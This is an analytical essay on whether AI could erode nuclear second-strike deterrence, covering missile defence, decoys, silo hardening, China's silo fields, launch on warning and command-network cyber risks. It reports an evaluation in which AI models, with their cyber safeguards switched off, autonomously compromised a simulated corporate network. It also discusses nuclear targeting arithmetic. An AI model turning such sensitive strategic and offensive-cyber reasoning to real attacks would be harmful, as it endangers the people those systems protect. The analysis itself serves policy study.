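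AI can help the defender design decoys by testing thousands of simulated shapes and materials against its own classifier. Fetter and Sankaran cite research in which inputs made to fool one program also fooled others that different teams had built. The camouflage pattern on model vehicles carried over poorly between programs, so a defender would be unwise to count on a decoy that fools its own classifier also fooling another. It would also have to check that the decoy survives launch and separates properly, which usually takes a flight test.

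In most respects, the defender sees the attacker's final design before the attacker sees the defender's. The attacker needs years to launch thousands of interceptor satellites, and the defender can track and count them from the ground during that time. The attacker may not see the best decoys until they are in flight, less than half an hour from impact. Software is the exception, because the attacker can update its classifier the night before a strike, when the decoys are already inside the missiles, though an update can't make up for never having seen those decoys.

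In a 2026 talk to physicists, *The "Golden Dome"*, Grego argued that extending American missile defences to counter Russian and Chinese missiles would be costly and ineffective, and would encourage a destabilising arms race. She and Lamb list more weapons, new kinds of delivery system and direct attacks on parts of the defences as likely responses. Grego works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of missile defence, but Russia's behaviour since 2002 gives her argument some support.

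### Russia's response to the American withdrawal of 2002

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would withdraw, and did so in June 2002. In March 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons and described them as Russia's answer to the withdrawal.

Avangard is a glide vehicle that a missile carries up and releases to fly through the upper atmosphere. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a very long range, and Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo.

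| System | Made public | Main tests | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avangard | March 2018 | Successes in 2016, a reported failure in October 2017, a success in December 2018 | December 2019 |
| Burevestnik | March 2018 | Reported crashes in 2017 and 2018, a reported 14,000 km flight in October 2025 | Not by the end of 2025 |
| Poseidon | November 2015, on Russian television | First reported run under nuclear power in October 2025 | Not by the end of 2025 |

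Russia deployed Avangard more than 17 years after America's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, although Soviet engineers had begun work on such a vehicle in the 1980s in response to President Reagan's plans for a missile shield. Money ran short after the Soviet Union collapsed, and several later flights failed. In 2018 American intelligence sources told reporters that Russia was also struggling to get carbon-fibre parts. The think tank CNAS (2022) counted two regiments with Avangard, or about a dozen missiles.

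Burevestnik's main problem was getting its nuclear engine to work safely in flight. In August 2019 an explosion on Russia's northern coast killed at least five nuclear specialists. American officials linked it to the recovery of a missile that had crashed into the sea.

Poseidon needed special submarines as well as a reactor small enough for a torpedo. The navy received the first submarine, Belgorod, in 2022. A shipyard began the second, Khabarovsk, in 2014 and launched it in November 2025. In *We Might Regret Golden Dome’s Greatest Ambition*, Facini and Stewart (2025) treat two Russian weapon demonstrations that autumn as a glimpse of how rivals will respond to Golden Dome.

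Russia put Avangard into service in 2019, 15 years after the United States installed its first ground-based interceptors in Alaska. Russia's deterrent stayed secure throughout that gap because 44 interceptors could never have stopped the more than 1,000 warheads already on its missiles. Russia therefore had little reason to hurry, and it could probably have moved faster in an emergency.

Avangard can evade existing American interceptors. According to Fetter and Sankaran, it glides at about 40 to 50 km, while the interceptors that protect large areas can't engage anything below 100 km, because the heat of flying through the air would blind their sensors. Other interceptors work at lower altitudes but can protect only small areas, such as an airfield. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that glide vehicles should strengthen deterrence and reduce the pressure to build more missiles.

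That conclusion holds only if the vehicles survive the first strike. Russia keeps Avangard in silos at known locations. If an attacker fired two warheads at each of 12 silos, and each warhead had a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, the attacker would have about an 89 per cent chance of destroying all 12 before launch. Poseidon is similarly vulnerable while it depends on one or two submarines that spend much of their time in port.

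### More warheads on existing missiles

One day after the withdrawal, on 14 June 2002, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. This let it keep heavy missiles that could carry up to ten warheads each. It then developed Yars, a version of its Topol-M missile with several warheads instead of one. Yars first flew in May 2007, and Russia had begun deploying it by 2010.

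Adding warheads can be quicker still when a country has kept spare ones and designed its missiles to carry them. *Deterrence Requirements and Low-Cost Nuclear Upload Options* (Payne and Schneider, 2025) cites estimates that the United States could go from about 960 to 1,626 warheads on its submarine missiles, and from about 400 to 1,000 on its land-based ones. The paper also notes that the United States could once load extra weapons onto its bombers within weeks, but lost most of that option when it decided in 2007 to eliminate most of its nuclear cruise missiles.

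Adding decoys to an existing missile can be slow. In the 1970s Britain modified its Polaris submarine missiles to get past Moscow's missile defences, in a secret project called Chevaline. The project took about a decade and cost around £1 billion, and the system entered service in 1982. Chevaline needed new hardware and a long series of test flights, whereas an American crew adding a spare warhead would use a design that engineers had tested years before.

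Multiple warheads also have two serious weaknesses. An interceptor that destroys a missile while its engines are burning destroys every warhead on board. A silo missile with ten warheads is also a more tempting target than one with a single warhead, because an attacker can destroy all ten using only one or two warheads. Extra warheads are safer on submarines and mobile launchers, as long as these stay hidden.

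### Which stages AI could have shortened

AI would have helped most with Avangard's calculations, such as how air flows around the vehicle at very high speed and how hot its surface gets. It might also have found the cause of a failed flight sooner. But engineers would still have had to build the next vehicle, prepare a missile and wait for a test range.

Suppose a programme needs ten test flights and can manage two a year, so testing takes five years. Analysing each flight faster saves almost no time if the next vehicle isn't ready. If better simulation makes four flights unnecessary, testing takes three years. Simulation might have prevented some of the failures of Burevestnik and Poseidon, but Russia would still have had to build the submarine Khabarovsk and test the weapons with real reactors.

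The times below are rough estimates from these cases.

| Defender's response | Warheads in space | Rising missiles | Time to field | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing all survivors together | Helps | Helps a great deal | At once, if orders get through | A little planning |
| Spare warheads on existing missiles | Helps | No help | Weeks to a few years | Almost nothing |
| Decoys | Help if convincing | No help | One to ten years | Design, and perhaps some flights |
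| Glide vehicles | Avoid most interceptors | No help | More than a decade | Design, and some flights |
| Cruise missiles and torpedoes | Avoid interceptors | Avoid interceptors | More than a decade | Design, but not reactors or submarines |

The second and third columns show how well each response works against interceptors that attack warheads in space and against those that attack rising missiles. AI seems to help most with decoys, because they are small and mostly need good design. But decoys do nothing against orbital interceptors, the most expensive part of the CBO's example system. A defender's best response to those interceptors is to have many missiles and a way to launch them together.

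### Preparing several ways to retaliate

Generous and colleagues propose readying a wide range of undeployed weapons, and they expect AI to help find new options. With that range ready, the United States would not have to guess which weakness a rival will discover with AI.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival finds a way to defeat each type of weapon over the next ten years. A country with one type has a 30 per cent chance of losing its deterrent. With three types whose weaknesses are unrelated, the chance falls to 2.7 per cent. If all three depend on the same communications network, a rival could defeat them all by shutting it down.

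"Readying" could mean anything from having drawings to having a working production line. Drawings would save the design time, but many years of the Russian programmes went to tests, reactors and submarines. To save most of that time, the United States would have to fly prototypes and keep factories ready to produce them. Rivals would see the flights and could reasonably suspect that deployment would follow.

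Generous and colleagues acknowledge the risk of an arms race. That risk looks especially high for the United States, because it would be preparing new nuclear weapons while building a national missile shield. A Chinese planner might conclude that the United States intended to strike first and use the shield to stop any Chinese weapons that survived. China could respond with new weapons of its own, which Americans would then cite as a reason for a larger shield.

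A state could limit the danger through its choice of weapon. Burevestnik's reported flight of 14,000 km took about 15 hours, so it would be nearly useless for destroying missiles that can launch within minutes. A glide vehicle is much more threatening. In Fetter and Sankaran's example, it arrives three minutes sooner than an ordinary warhead, and ground-based radar detects it nine minutes later than it would detect the warhead. A state that wants only to retaliate can use slow weapons, but fighter aircraft would have hours to look for a slow cruise missile, and nuclear engines risk accidents like the one in 2019.

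A country can also use interceptors to protect its own nuclear weapons. The Atlantic Council favours "preferential" defence of American nuclear forces, which means protecting only some sites. Suppose a country has 200 silos and enough interceptors to stop two warheads at each of 20, and keeps secret which 20 it has chosen. If the interceptors work perfectly, an attacker that wants to destroy every silo has to aim two extra warheads at each of the 200, because it can't tell which are protected. It therefore needs 400 extra warheads to overcome interceptors that can stop 40.

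## Hardened sites, command networks and higher alert

A defender that can't shield its silos with interceptors can strengthen them or dig more, but both take years. Repairing a flaw in the network that carries the launch order may take days or months. Raising the alert level may take only a command, but it is the measure most likely to start a nuclear war by mistake.

### Accuracy against concrete

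A nuclear explosion destroys a silo if it goes off within a certain distance, called the lethal radius. Warheads scatter around the point they are aimed at, and engineers measure accuracy by the radius of the circle in which half of them land. The chance that one warhead destroys the silo is then

1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / accuracy radius)²)

When the two radii are equal, the chance of destroying the target is 50 per cent. If the warheads land half as far from the target, it rises to 94 per cent. Doubling their explosive power raises it only to 67 per cent, because the lethal radius grows with the cube root of the power.

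The same cube-root relationship limits the benefit of hardening. Doubling the blast pressure a silo can withstand shrinks the lethal radius by about a fifth, which lowers the chance of destroying the silo from 50 to 35 per cent. To cancel a halving of the accuracy radius, the silo would have to withstand eight times the pressure.

This is why the improvement Lieber and Press report in American submarine warheads is so bad for silos. A rise from 9 to 90 per cent means the ratio of the two radii grew about fivefold, although more powerful warheads may account for part of that. To get back to 9 per cent by hardening alone, a defender would need silos about 120 times stronger. A silo built for 2,000 pounds per square inch would have to withstand 240,000, roughly ten times the crushing strength of ultra-high-performance concrete. A command bunker can be buried deeper instead, but a silo has to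 open at the surface to launch its missile.

Their calculation assumes that the attacker knows where every silo is, which is usually true, and that the missiles are still inside. In the earlier sum, two warheads aimed at each of 200 silos left about two standing. If one attacking missile in ten fails, about seven silos survive when the two warheads aimed at each silo come from different missiles, and about 22 survive when both come from the same missile.

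Better guidance would therefore add little for the attacker. Halving the accuracy radius again would raise the chance that working warheads destroy a silo from 90 per cent to 99.99, but some missiles would still fail. AI might help engineers find out why they fail, though test flights would still be needed to confirm the repair. The defender's better option is to build more silos, since the attacker would need another two warheads for each one.

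### China's 320 new silos

China is the best recent example of how long this takes. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts 320 new silos for solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles in three desert fields: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. China is also building 30 silos for older liquid-fuelled missiles in its mountains. The desert silos are about 3 km apart, and the fields are out of range of American conventional cruise missiles.

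| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Construction begins |
| June 2021 | The first press report appears |
| April to May 2024 | Covers go up over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably for repairs to their lids |
| December 2025 | The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 silos |
| March 2026 | Tunnelling continues at Yumen, perhaps for warhead storage |

The public learned of the silos about 15 months after work began. American intelligence may have known sooner.

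Nobody outside the governments concerned can say with confidence how many silos hold missiles. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) reports that the Federation of American Scientists has monitored all three fields in commercial satellite images but has not found enough evidence to confirm the Pentagon's figure. The Pentagon may be relying on spies or intercepted messages. The completion dates are also uncertain. The reference page *Nuclear Arsenal of China* says Yumen was finished in early 2022 and Hami by the middle of that year, but Kristensen and colleagues still saw construction at all three fields in 2026 and think full operation may be some years off. The earlier dates may refer only to the silo holes, and the later ones to everything a crew needs to fire.

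Even on the Pentagon's count, China had filled only about a third of the silos after nearly six years. A shortage of missiles seems to be one reason. The Pentagon credited China with 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles, silos and vehicles combined, but only 400 missiles. The number of launchers had grown by 50 in a year, while the number of missiles hadn't grown.

Warheads also take time to produce. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s, with production slower than in earlier years, and expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. It has not repeated its 2022 projection of 1,500 by 2035. China's existing plutonium and enriched uranium might be enough for about 1,000 warheads, but a much larger stockpile would require new production. The reactors that could supply the plutonium have been slow to start up.

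AI-assisted design would have saved very little of this time. China has kept missiles in silos since the early 1980s and already had a missile to put in the new ones. It still needed excavation, factories and nuclear material. Its missile industry and related sites have added 21 million square feet of buildings since 2020, according to a CNN investigation that Kristensen and colleagues cite. AI could help run those factories, within the limits on faster construction described earlier. It might also have spotted the faulty silo lids, which American intelligence blamed on corruption, although an honest inspector could have found them without AI.

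An empty silo can still protect the loaded ones if the attacker can't tell them apart. Attacking all of China's 320 silos with two warheads each would take 640 warheads, nearly half of the roughly 1,360 that the United States has on its missiles. If the attacker knew which 100 held missiles, it would need only 200. China therefore had reason to build silos faster than it could build missiles, and to hide which ones it loaded. The Pentagon claims to know roughly how many are loaded, but that doesn't show whether it knows which ones.

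Once all 320 silos are full, the same attack with the same share of duds would leave about a dozen missiles. If each carried one warhead and all of them got through, the number of warheads would be close to the lower end of Glaser and Fetter's range for meaningful damage limitation. That is a small gain from such a large project, unless China can launch before the attack lands.

Fear of a first strike was probably not China's only motive for building the silos. In work for the China Aerospace Studies Institute described by Asia Times, Emily Gill thinks Chinese leaders worry that American sensors and precision weapons could destroy their small force before it could retaliate. Kristensen and colleagues also cite missile defences, national prestige and a wish for higher readiness. China says little about the silos. Liang (2026) reports in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that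 China's latest policy paper still promises no first use of nuclear weapons and a force at "the minimum level required for national security".

### Finding software flaws and fixing them

A surviving missile is useless if its crew never receives the order to fire. Much of the network that carries such orders is software, and AI has made it much faster to search software for weaknesses.

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. No model had beaten even the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

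The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Twelve successes out of 12 are still consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent. That rate would be good enough for a criminal, who can try another company after a failure, but not for a state that plans to disarm a nuclear power in one attempt.

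Defenders can run the same models on their own software, and they have the advantage of owning the code, but fixing the flaws they find is harder. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used its models to look for flaws in widely used software. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings as of early November. Its public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that it had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 per cent of the flaws reported to maintainers had therefore been fixed.

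The gap between findings and fixes was also widening. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September while the ledger gained 15 fixes, a ratio of nearly 800 to 1.

Human checking slowed much of the work. In October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, so some of the 4,866 may not be real. The maintainer of cURL, a program that transfers data over the internet, received 45 reports, examined 34 and found that 19 of them described no vulnerability.

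These figures understate how quickly organisations repair software they control. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the public ledger covers only open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and omits flaws that companies find and quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The Next Web adds that Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly updates. Even so, Anthropic acknowledges that finding flaws is now much easier than fixing them.

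Like Oracle, a military command network has paid engineers, but they also have to prove that each repair doesn't break something else. If AI found 200 flaws overnight, and five teams each needed two weeks to repair and test one, the work would take 80 weeks. AI can write a repair in minutes and can probably run many of the tests, but someone still has to decide whether the system is safe to use again.

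Small delays in repair can undo much of the defender's advantage from searching. In the earlier example of a program with ten flaws, the attacker's chance of having a usable one fell to about 9 per cent when both sides found 99 per cent of the flaws and the defender repaired all those it found. If, when the attack comes, the defender has repaired only nine tenths of the flaws it found, the chance is 68 per cent. If it has repaired half, the attacker is almost certain to have a usable flaw.

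### Why nuclear command networks may be harder to defeat

Nuclear command networks differ from the institute's simulated company in ways that mostly help the defender. Parts of them have no connection to the internet. Some rely on old analogue equipment with little or no software to exploit. They also have several ways to send the same order, such as satellites, land lines and radio transmitters on aircraft.

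An attacker has to defeat all of these links at about the same time. If there are five independent links and the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of cutting each, its chance of cutting all five is 33 per cent. Shared software could raise that towards 80 per cent. A country that replaces five old systems with one modern standard may therefore make its network easier to maintain but also easier to disable.

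The number of systems makes the defender's own job harder. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). Shanahan, a retired American general, writes that no current model or simulation can capture how the whole network would behave in a real crisis.

If the owner can't simulate the network, an outsider has much less chance of doing so. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 attempts at a copy that didn't change while it worked. An attacker planning a disarming strike has no such copy and, as Winter-Levy pointed out, can't safely practise on the real network. The attacker can't be sure that a flaw it found last year still exists, and it can't easily learn about a backup link that the defender never uses in peacetime.

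The defender can often respond to an intrusion before repairing anything, by disconnecting the suspect system and sending messages another way. Crews can make this change of procedure in hours if they have rehearsed it. AI adds little here, apart from helping the defender notice the intrusion sooner.

Isolating the launch network protects the launch order better than it protects the information leaders use to decide whether to give it. Shanahan warns that AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems will influence nuclear decisions indirectly, and that leaders may not know AI contributed to what they are told. An attacker could try to corrupt those systems without access to the launch network, perhaps to delay retaliation by making the defender doubt a genuine warning.

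The attacker also depends on networks. Gottemoeller argues in *The Standstill Conundrum* that interference with command and communications makes a perfectly timed strike by scattered forces far-fetched. Delaying just part of the attack by half an hour would be enough for some of the defender's missiles to escape.

### Launch on warning

Launch on warning makes the accuracy of the attacker's warheads almost irrelevant. In the example with duds, about a dozen of China's 320 silo missiles would survive if China waited for the attack to land. If it had a 70 per cent chance of detecting the attack, deciding and launching in time, it would launch 224 missiles on average, more than any feasible extra hardening of the silos could save.

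A state that already has warning satellites, loaded silos and trained crews can adopt a policy of launching before an attack lands in a day. The United States and Russia have had these means for decades, and both describe the ability to launch this way as necessary and stabilising. China has had to build most of these means. The Pentagon counted five Chinese early-warning satellites by early 2025. Korda reports that, according to the Pentagon, the satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

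Li calculated that a missile from an American submarine would reach China's mobile launchers in 14 minutes, though it might take longer to reach silos deep in the interior. If the alert takes four minutes, and radar confirmation and launch together take another five, Chinese leaders have five minutes to decide whether the attack is real and whether to start a nuclear war.

It is uncertain whether China has adopted such a policy. In a November 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. Its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. It is unclear from the account whether the missiles were nuclear. Kristensen and colleagues caution that China may only want the option of launching quickly in a crisis. They also think China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, so it would have to fit them to missiles before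 it could launch on warning. Recent purges of senior officers may have made China's leaders less willing to hand over warheads.

The danger is false alarms. If warning sensors produce one convincing false alarm every ten years, and a real surprise attack would come once in 10,000 years, there are 1,000 false alarms for every real attack. Even a very good sensor doesn't change that ratio much as long as real attacks are so rare. During a severe crisis, an alarm is more likely to be real, but leaders are also more willing to believe a false one.

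In 1983 the Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz uses the case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* to explain what could go wrong with AI. A program for recognising attacks would have to learn mostly from simulations, because there have been no real nuclear missile attacks. Its operators might also trust it too much. In one experiment he cites, people monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid missed, and followed its advice when other evidence showed it was wrong.

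AI could also make launch on warning somewhat safer. Horowitz notes that recognizing a launch faster would give leaders more time to think. If software cut the four-minute alert to two, leaders would have seven minutes to decide instead of five. They would benefit only if they used the extra time to check the warning. If a military responded by dismissing some of its watch officers, it would lose the people most likely to catch an error.

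Progress in finding submarines and mobile launchers could spread this pressure to forces that now avoid it. A hidden submarine doesn't have to fire quickly, because its crew can wait for days to learn what has happened. Gottemoeller expects that if concealment fails, submarines and mobile missiles will come under the same use-or-lose pressure as silos. All of them would then have to be on high alert.

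### Delegation, and the risks that frightened states accept

Launch on warning works only while someone with the authority to order it is alive and reachable. A defender that fears losing its leaders can delegate that authority to military commanders in advance. This requires no new hardware if the commanders already have the codes and communications they need, and a government could do it within hours.

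Each additional person with launch authority adds to the risk of a mistaken or unauthorised launch. If ten commanders each had a one in 1,000 chance per year of launching wrongly, the combined risk would be about 1 per cent a year. A government could limit this risk by delegating only during a crisis, but the commanders would then be frightened, tired and perhaps cut off from news.

The Soviet Perimeter system, as Horowitz describes it, would have combined delegation with automation. In most accounts, it would have tried to contact the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order. None of this would have required machine learning or a modern computer. Experts still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

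AI mainly gives states a reason to consider such measures and a tempting way to automate them. Horowitz's central argument is that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. A confident state can keep slower analogue procedures and leave judgements to people, but one that expects to lose its weapons or leaders within minutes may accept an unreliable machine because it thinks the alternative is worse. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted than the United States. He thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons may fit the same pattern, since Russia sees itself as weaker in conventional war.

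Horowitz adds that authoritarian leaders may also like automation because it leaves fewer soldiers who could disobey. But militaries want weapons that work and that they control, which should make them cautious about it. He acknowledges that there is little evidence for any of this, and a few Cold War cases can't show how today's governments would react to AI.

The evidence on what governments are doing now is also mixed. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. A year later, Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to integrate AI tools into both conventional and nuclear command. Things may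 have changed in that year. The two may also differ on what counts as putting AI into nuclear command, since software that summarises intelligence for a nuclear commander might or might not qualify. Keeping a human in charge is a weak safeguard if that person has five minutes to decide and relies on a program's summary.

If Horowitz is right, an attacker's AI programme can increase the danger even if it never locates a launcher, as long as the defender believes that it might. An attacker that boasts about its surveillance to gain an advantage in a crisis could push the defender into a posture in which a faulty sensor is enough to start a war.

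### Whether a riskier posture counts as keeping pace

Measured only by the exposure gap, a defender that adopts launch on warning has kept pace. Its missiles can retaliate again, and no other measure would have restored that ability as quickly. But the exposure gap leaves out the chance of a mistaken launch, and the purpose of a second-strike capability is to make nuclear war less likely. If launch on warning cuts the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 but adds a one in 1,000 chance of a mistaken launch, it makes nuclear war more likely. If the chance of a deliberate attack were instead one in 50 and launch on warning halved it, the policy would be worth the added risk.

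Nobody knows these numbers. Supporters of high alert can point out that the United States and Russia have kept forces on it for decades without a mistaken launch. Sixty years without one is reassuring, but it is still consistent with a risk of nearly 5 per cent a year.

How much the posture adds also depends on what else the defender has. If all of a country's missiles are in silos, launching on warning could let it retaliate with hundreds instead of a dozen. A country with several undetected submarines can already strike back, so it would accept the same risk of error for much less benefit. Kristensen and colleagues think China doesn't need missiles on alert in peacetime either, because enough launchers scattered through mountain tunnels would survive. They expect an attack to follow a period of tension, which would give China time to prepare. CSIS assumed a surprise attack on launchers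 in their garrisons and found that very few would survive. The case for high alert is therefore much stronger if an attack could come without warning, which most specialists consider unlikely.

The risk from high alert also grows with its duration. At one in 1,000 a year, it adds about 0.4 per cent over a four-year exposure gap while the defender builds something safer, and nearly 4 per cent over 40 years. A temporary alert can be a reasonable way to gain time, but it is easy to keep because it is cheap and rivals respond with high alert of their own. It should count as keeping pace only if the defender is building a replacement and can stand down when the replacement is ready.

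Slow countermeasures such as silos and tunnels look better by this standard. They take years to build, but a leader who trusts them has less reason to fire at the first alarm. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger Chinese force could make China's leaders less anxious about survival and less likely to overreact. But silos can also make matters worse if China loads them with missiles, puts the missiles on alert and relies on launching them within minutes.

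A mistaken launch would also endanger the attacker, since its cities are the likely target. Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation, but the major powers have held no sustained talks on how to do it. A country with quiet submarines could do this alone and lose little, but one that depends on silos would give up most of its ability to retaliate, and would probably want assurance first that its rival wasn't trying to disarm it.

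## When one side has better AI

In most of the examples so far, both sides have had the same AI. Pimpale thinks either the United States or China will probably pull ahead, and that by the mid-2030s the leader could use its advantage to gain the ability to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. The AI he has in mind does almost all routine office work and most programming, and works without stopping, but it isn't superintelligent.

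### Pimpale's argument

The argument has four steps.

1. AI takes over most engineering work. One engineer directs many AI agents and does only what they can't do, such as running experiments.
2. Much of the price of military hardware is the price of that work, so the leader's missiles, satellites and interceptors become about ten times cheaper. The laggard's prices stay where they were.
3. The cost-exchange ratio reverses. Stopping one more missile now costs the leader less than the missile costs the laggard.
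4. The leader defeats each countermeasure faster than the laggard can produce the next one.

His longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that a state could reach this position two to five years after gaining a large enough lead. The plan's missile shield alone would take three to five years to build, so two years looks too short. Even five years would be less than China has needed to load about a third of its new silos.

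The essay's preferred scenario is a surprise attack in peacetime, when most of the defender's weapons would be in known places and the attacker would have to search only for the few submarines at sea.

The first step is the most plausible. Pimpale concedes that AI in 2026 reasons poorly about physical objects, but he expects AI companies to fix this with better training data. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives some support for that expectation. It reports that scores on a test about assembling IKEA furniture rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, though furniture is much simpler than a rocket engine.

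### From cheaper design to cheaper weapons

For the second step, Pimpale uses the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. By his figures, 28 to 48 per cent of their spending goes on research and development, 21 or 22 per cent on sales and administration, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on making and launching the rockets.

If AI did all the research, development and administration for free, the companies would still have to pay to make and launch rockets. Their costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. To become ten times cheaper, they would also have to cut the remaining costs by between two thirds and four fifths.

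Pimpale thinks much of that is possible without better robots, because the category includes the salaries of quality and test engineers, as well as parts whose price reflects someone else's design work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine its orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and testing, spread over few sales.

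But this reasoning works best for things made in small numbers. Suppose an interceptor costs $5 billion to design and $1 million to make. If the attacker buys 1,000, each costs $6 million including design, and free design would cut that to $1 million. If it buys 100,000, each costs $1.05 million, and free design would save less than 5 per cent. Pimpale's plan calls for about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Mass production would lower their price with or without AI.

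The estimates for particular weapons have a similar weakness. The longer essay estimates that the price of a ground-based interceptor would fall from $70 million to about $3 million. But it also suggests that a company like SpaceX could already build one for a quarter of today's price, so AI accounts for only about a sixfold drop. Each interceptor now sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, and AI would barely reduce the cost of digging and pouring concrete. The combined cost of interceptor and silo would fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than a fourfold drop. Pimpale proposes grouping interceptors in batteries to share the construction cost.

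Pimpale estimates that 100,000 orbital interceptors would cost about $20 billion, half of it for launch. The Congressional Budget Office assumed $22 million per interceptor for Golden Dome. At that price, 100,000 would cost $2.2 trillion, and a tenfold saving would still leave $220 billion. Pimpale's figure is much lower because he starts from a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, a system of small orbital interceptors that the United States never built, and assumes that launch prices fall to $100 per kilogram. At the $1,600 per kilogram he gives as the current price for the Falcon 9 rocket, launch alone would cost $160 billion.

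### Does the ratio reverse?

Pimpale illustrates the third step with a $1 million missile and an interceptor whose price has dropped from $10 million to $100,000. That is a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would make the interceptor cost $1 million, the same as the missile. In the earlier example with decoys and spare interceptors, the defender spent $100 for every $1 the attacker spent. A tenfold fall would reduce that to $10, a large improvement that still leaves the defender spending more than the attacker.

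Orbital interceptors do worse, even at his prices. The longer essay assumes that a constellation needs about 10,000 interceptors for every missile in a salvo fired from one place. At $200,000 per interceptor, including launch, the attacker would spend $2 billion to stop each additional missile. Even if that missile cost the defender $100 million, a hundred times his round figure, the attacker would spend 20 times as much.

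The defender's missiles also have to survive the first strike. If only one in ten does, the defender must buy ten to add one to the salvo, and the ratio falls to 2 to 1. Finding submarines and launchers before they fire therefore matters far more to the attacker's budget than cheaper satellites do. The large ratio also disappears if the surviving missiles are launched one at a time from different places, since each would face fresh interceptors.

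### What the laggard could do

The first option in Pimpale's chapter on the defender's options is building more weapons. He thinks this works at first, even for a state with little AI, since everybody knows how to make missiles and silos. His objection is that past arms races slowed down because they became too expensive for both sides, but in the long run a side whose costs keep falling has a reason to continue.

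The side with weaker AI could also try to narrow the gap by cutting off the leader's supply of chips, sabotaging the training of its new models or stealing finished ones. Pimpale thinks several kinds of cyberattack together might delay the leader by some months. Theft seems more useful to a defender than sabotage, because it improves the defender's own engineering, and a spy caught sabotaging a model can no longer steal it. Bombing data centres would be far more dangerous, since the missiles might look like the start of a nuclear war. It could also come too late, because trained models take little computing power to run and the leader could keep using the ones it had.

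As a last resort, he considers "doomsday" weapons, such as a bomb that the laggard would explode on its own soil to spread as much fallout as possible. No shield could intercept it, but most of the fallout would land on the laggard itself, and the leader could destroy the bomb in a first strike like any other fixed target.

He prefers a treaty, but expects a harsh one. The leader would bargain on the strength it expected to have in a few years, so the terms would get worse the longer the laggard waited. The leader would also have to make its promises believable. He suggests, for example, that it could deposit weapon designs or an AI model with a third party, who would release them to the laggard if the leader cheated. AI inspectors could also examine secret sites and then have their memories erased. Nobody has tried these ideas between nuclear rivals.

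### Do cheap countermeasures stay cheap?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that many of the measures that protect launchers and submarines are simple. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the defender doesn't need equally advanced technology to use them. Hanging a net over a road, for example, requires no AI. He added that even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a state from smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory beforehand, much as Ukraine smuggled weapons deep into Russia to attack airfields.

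Pimpale agrees that the first round is easy for the defender. His example is mobile launchers. When radar satellites threaten them, the defender covers remote roads with metal mesh and cloth. The attacker then launches satellites that use lasers to detect engine exhaust seeping out of the covered roads. The defender must then seal the covered roads and scrub the air inside, or run electric launchers on a powered rail. The result resembles the schemes that the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and abandoned. The launchers are no longer cheap or able to use ordinary roads, which was their original advantage.

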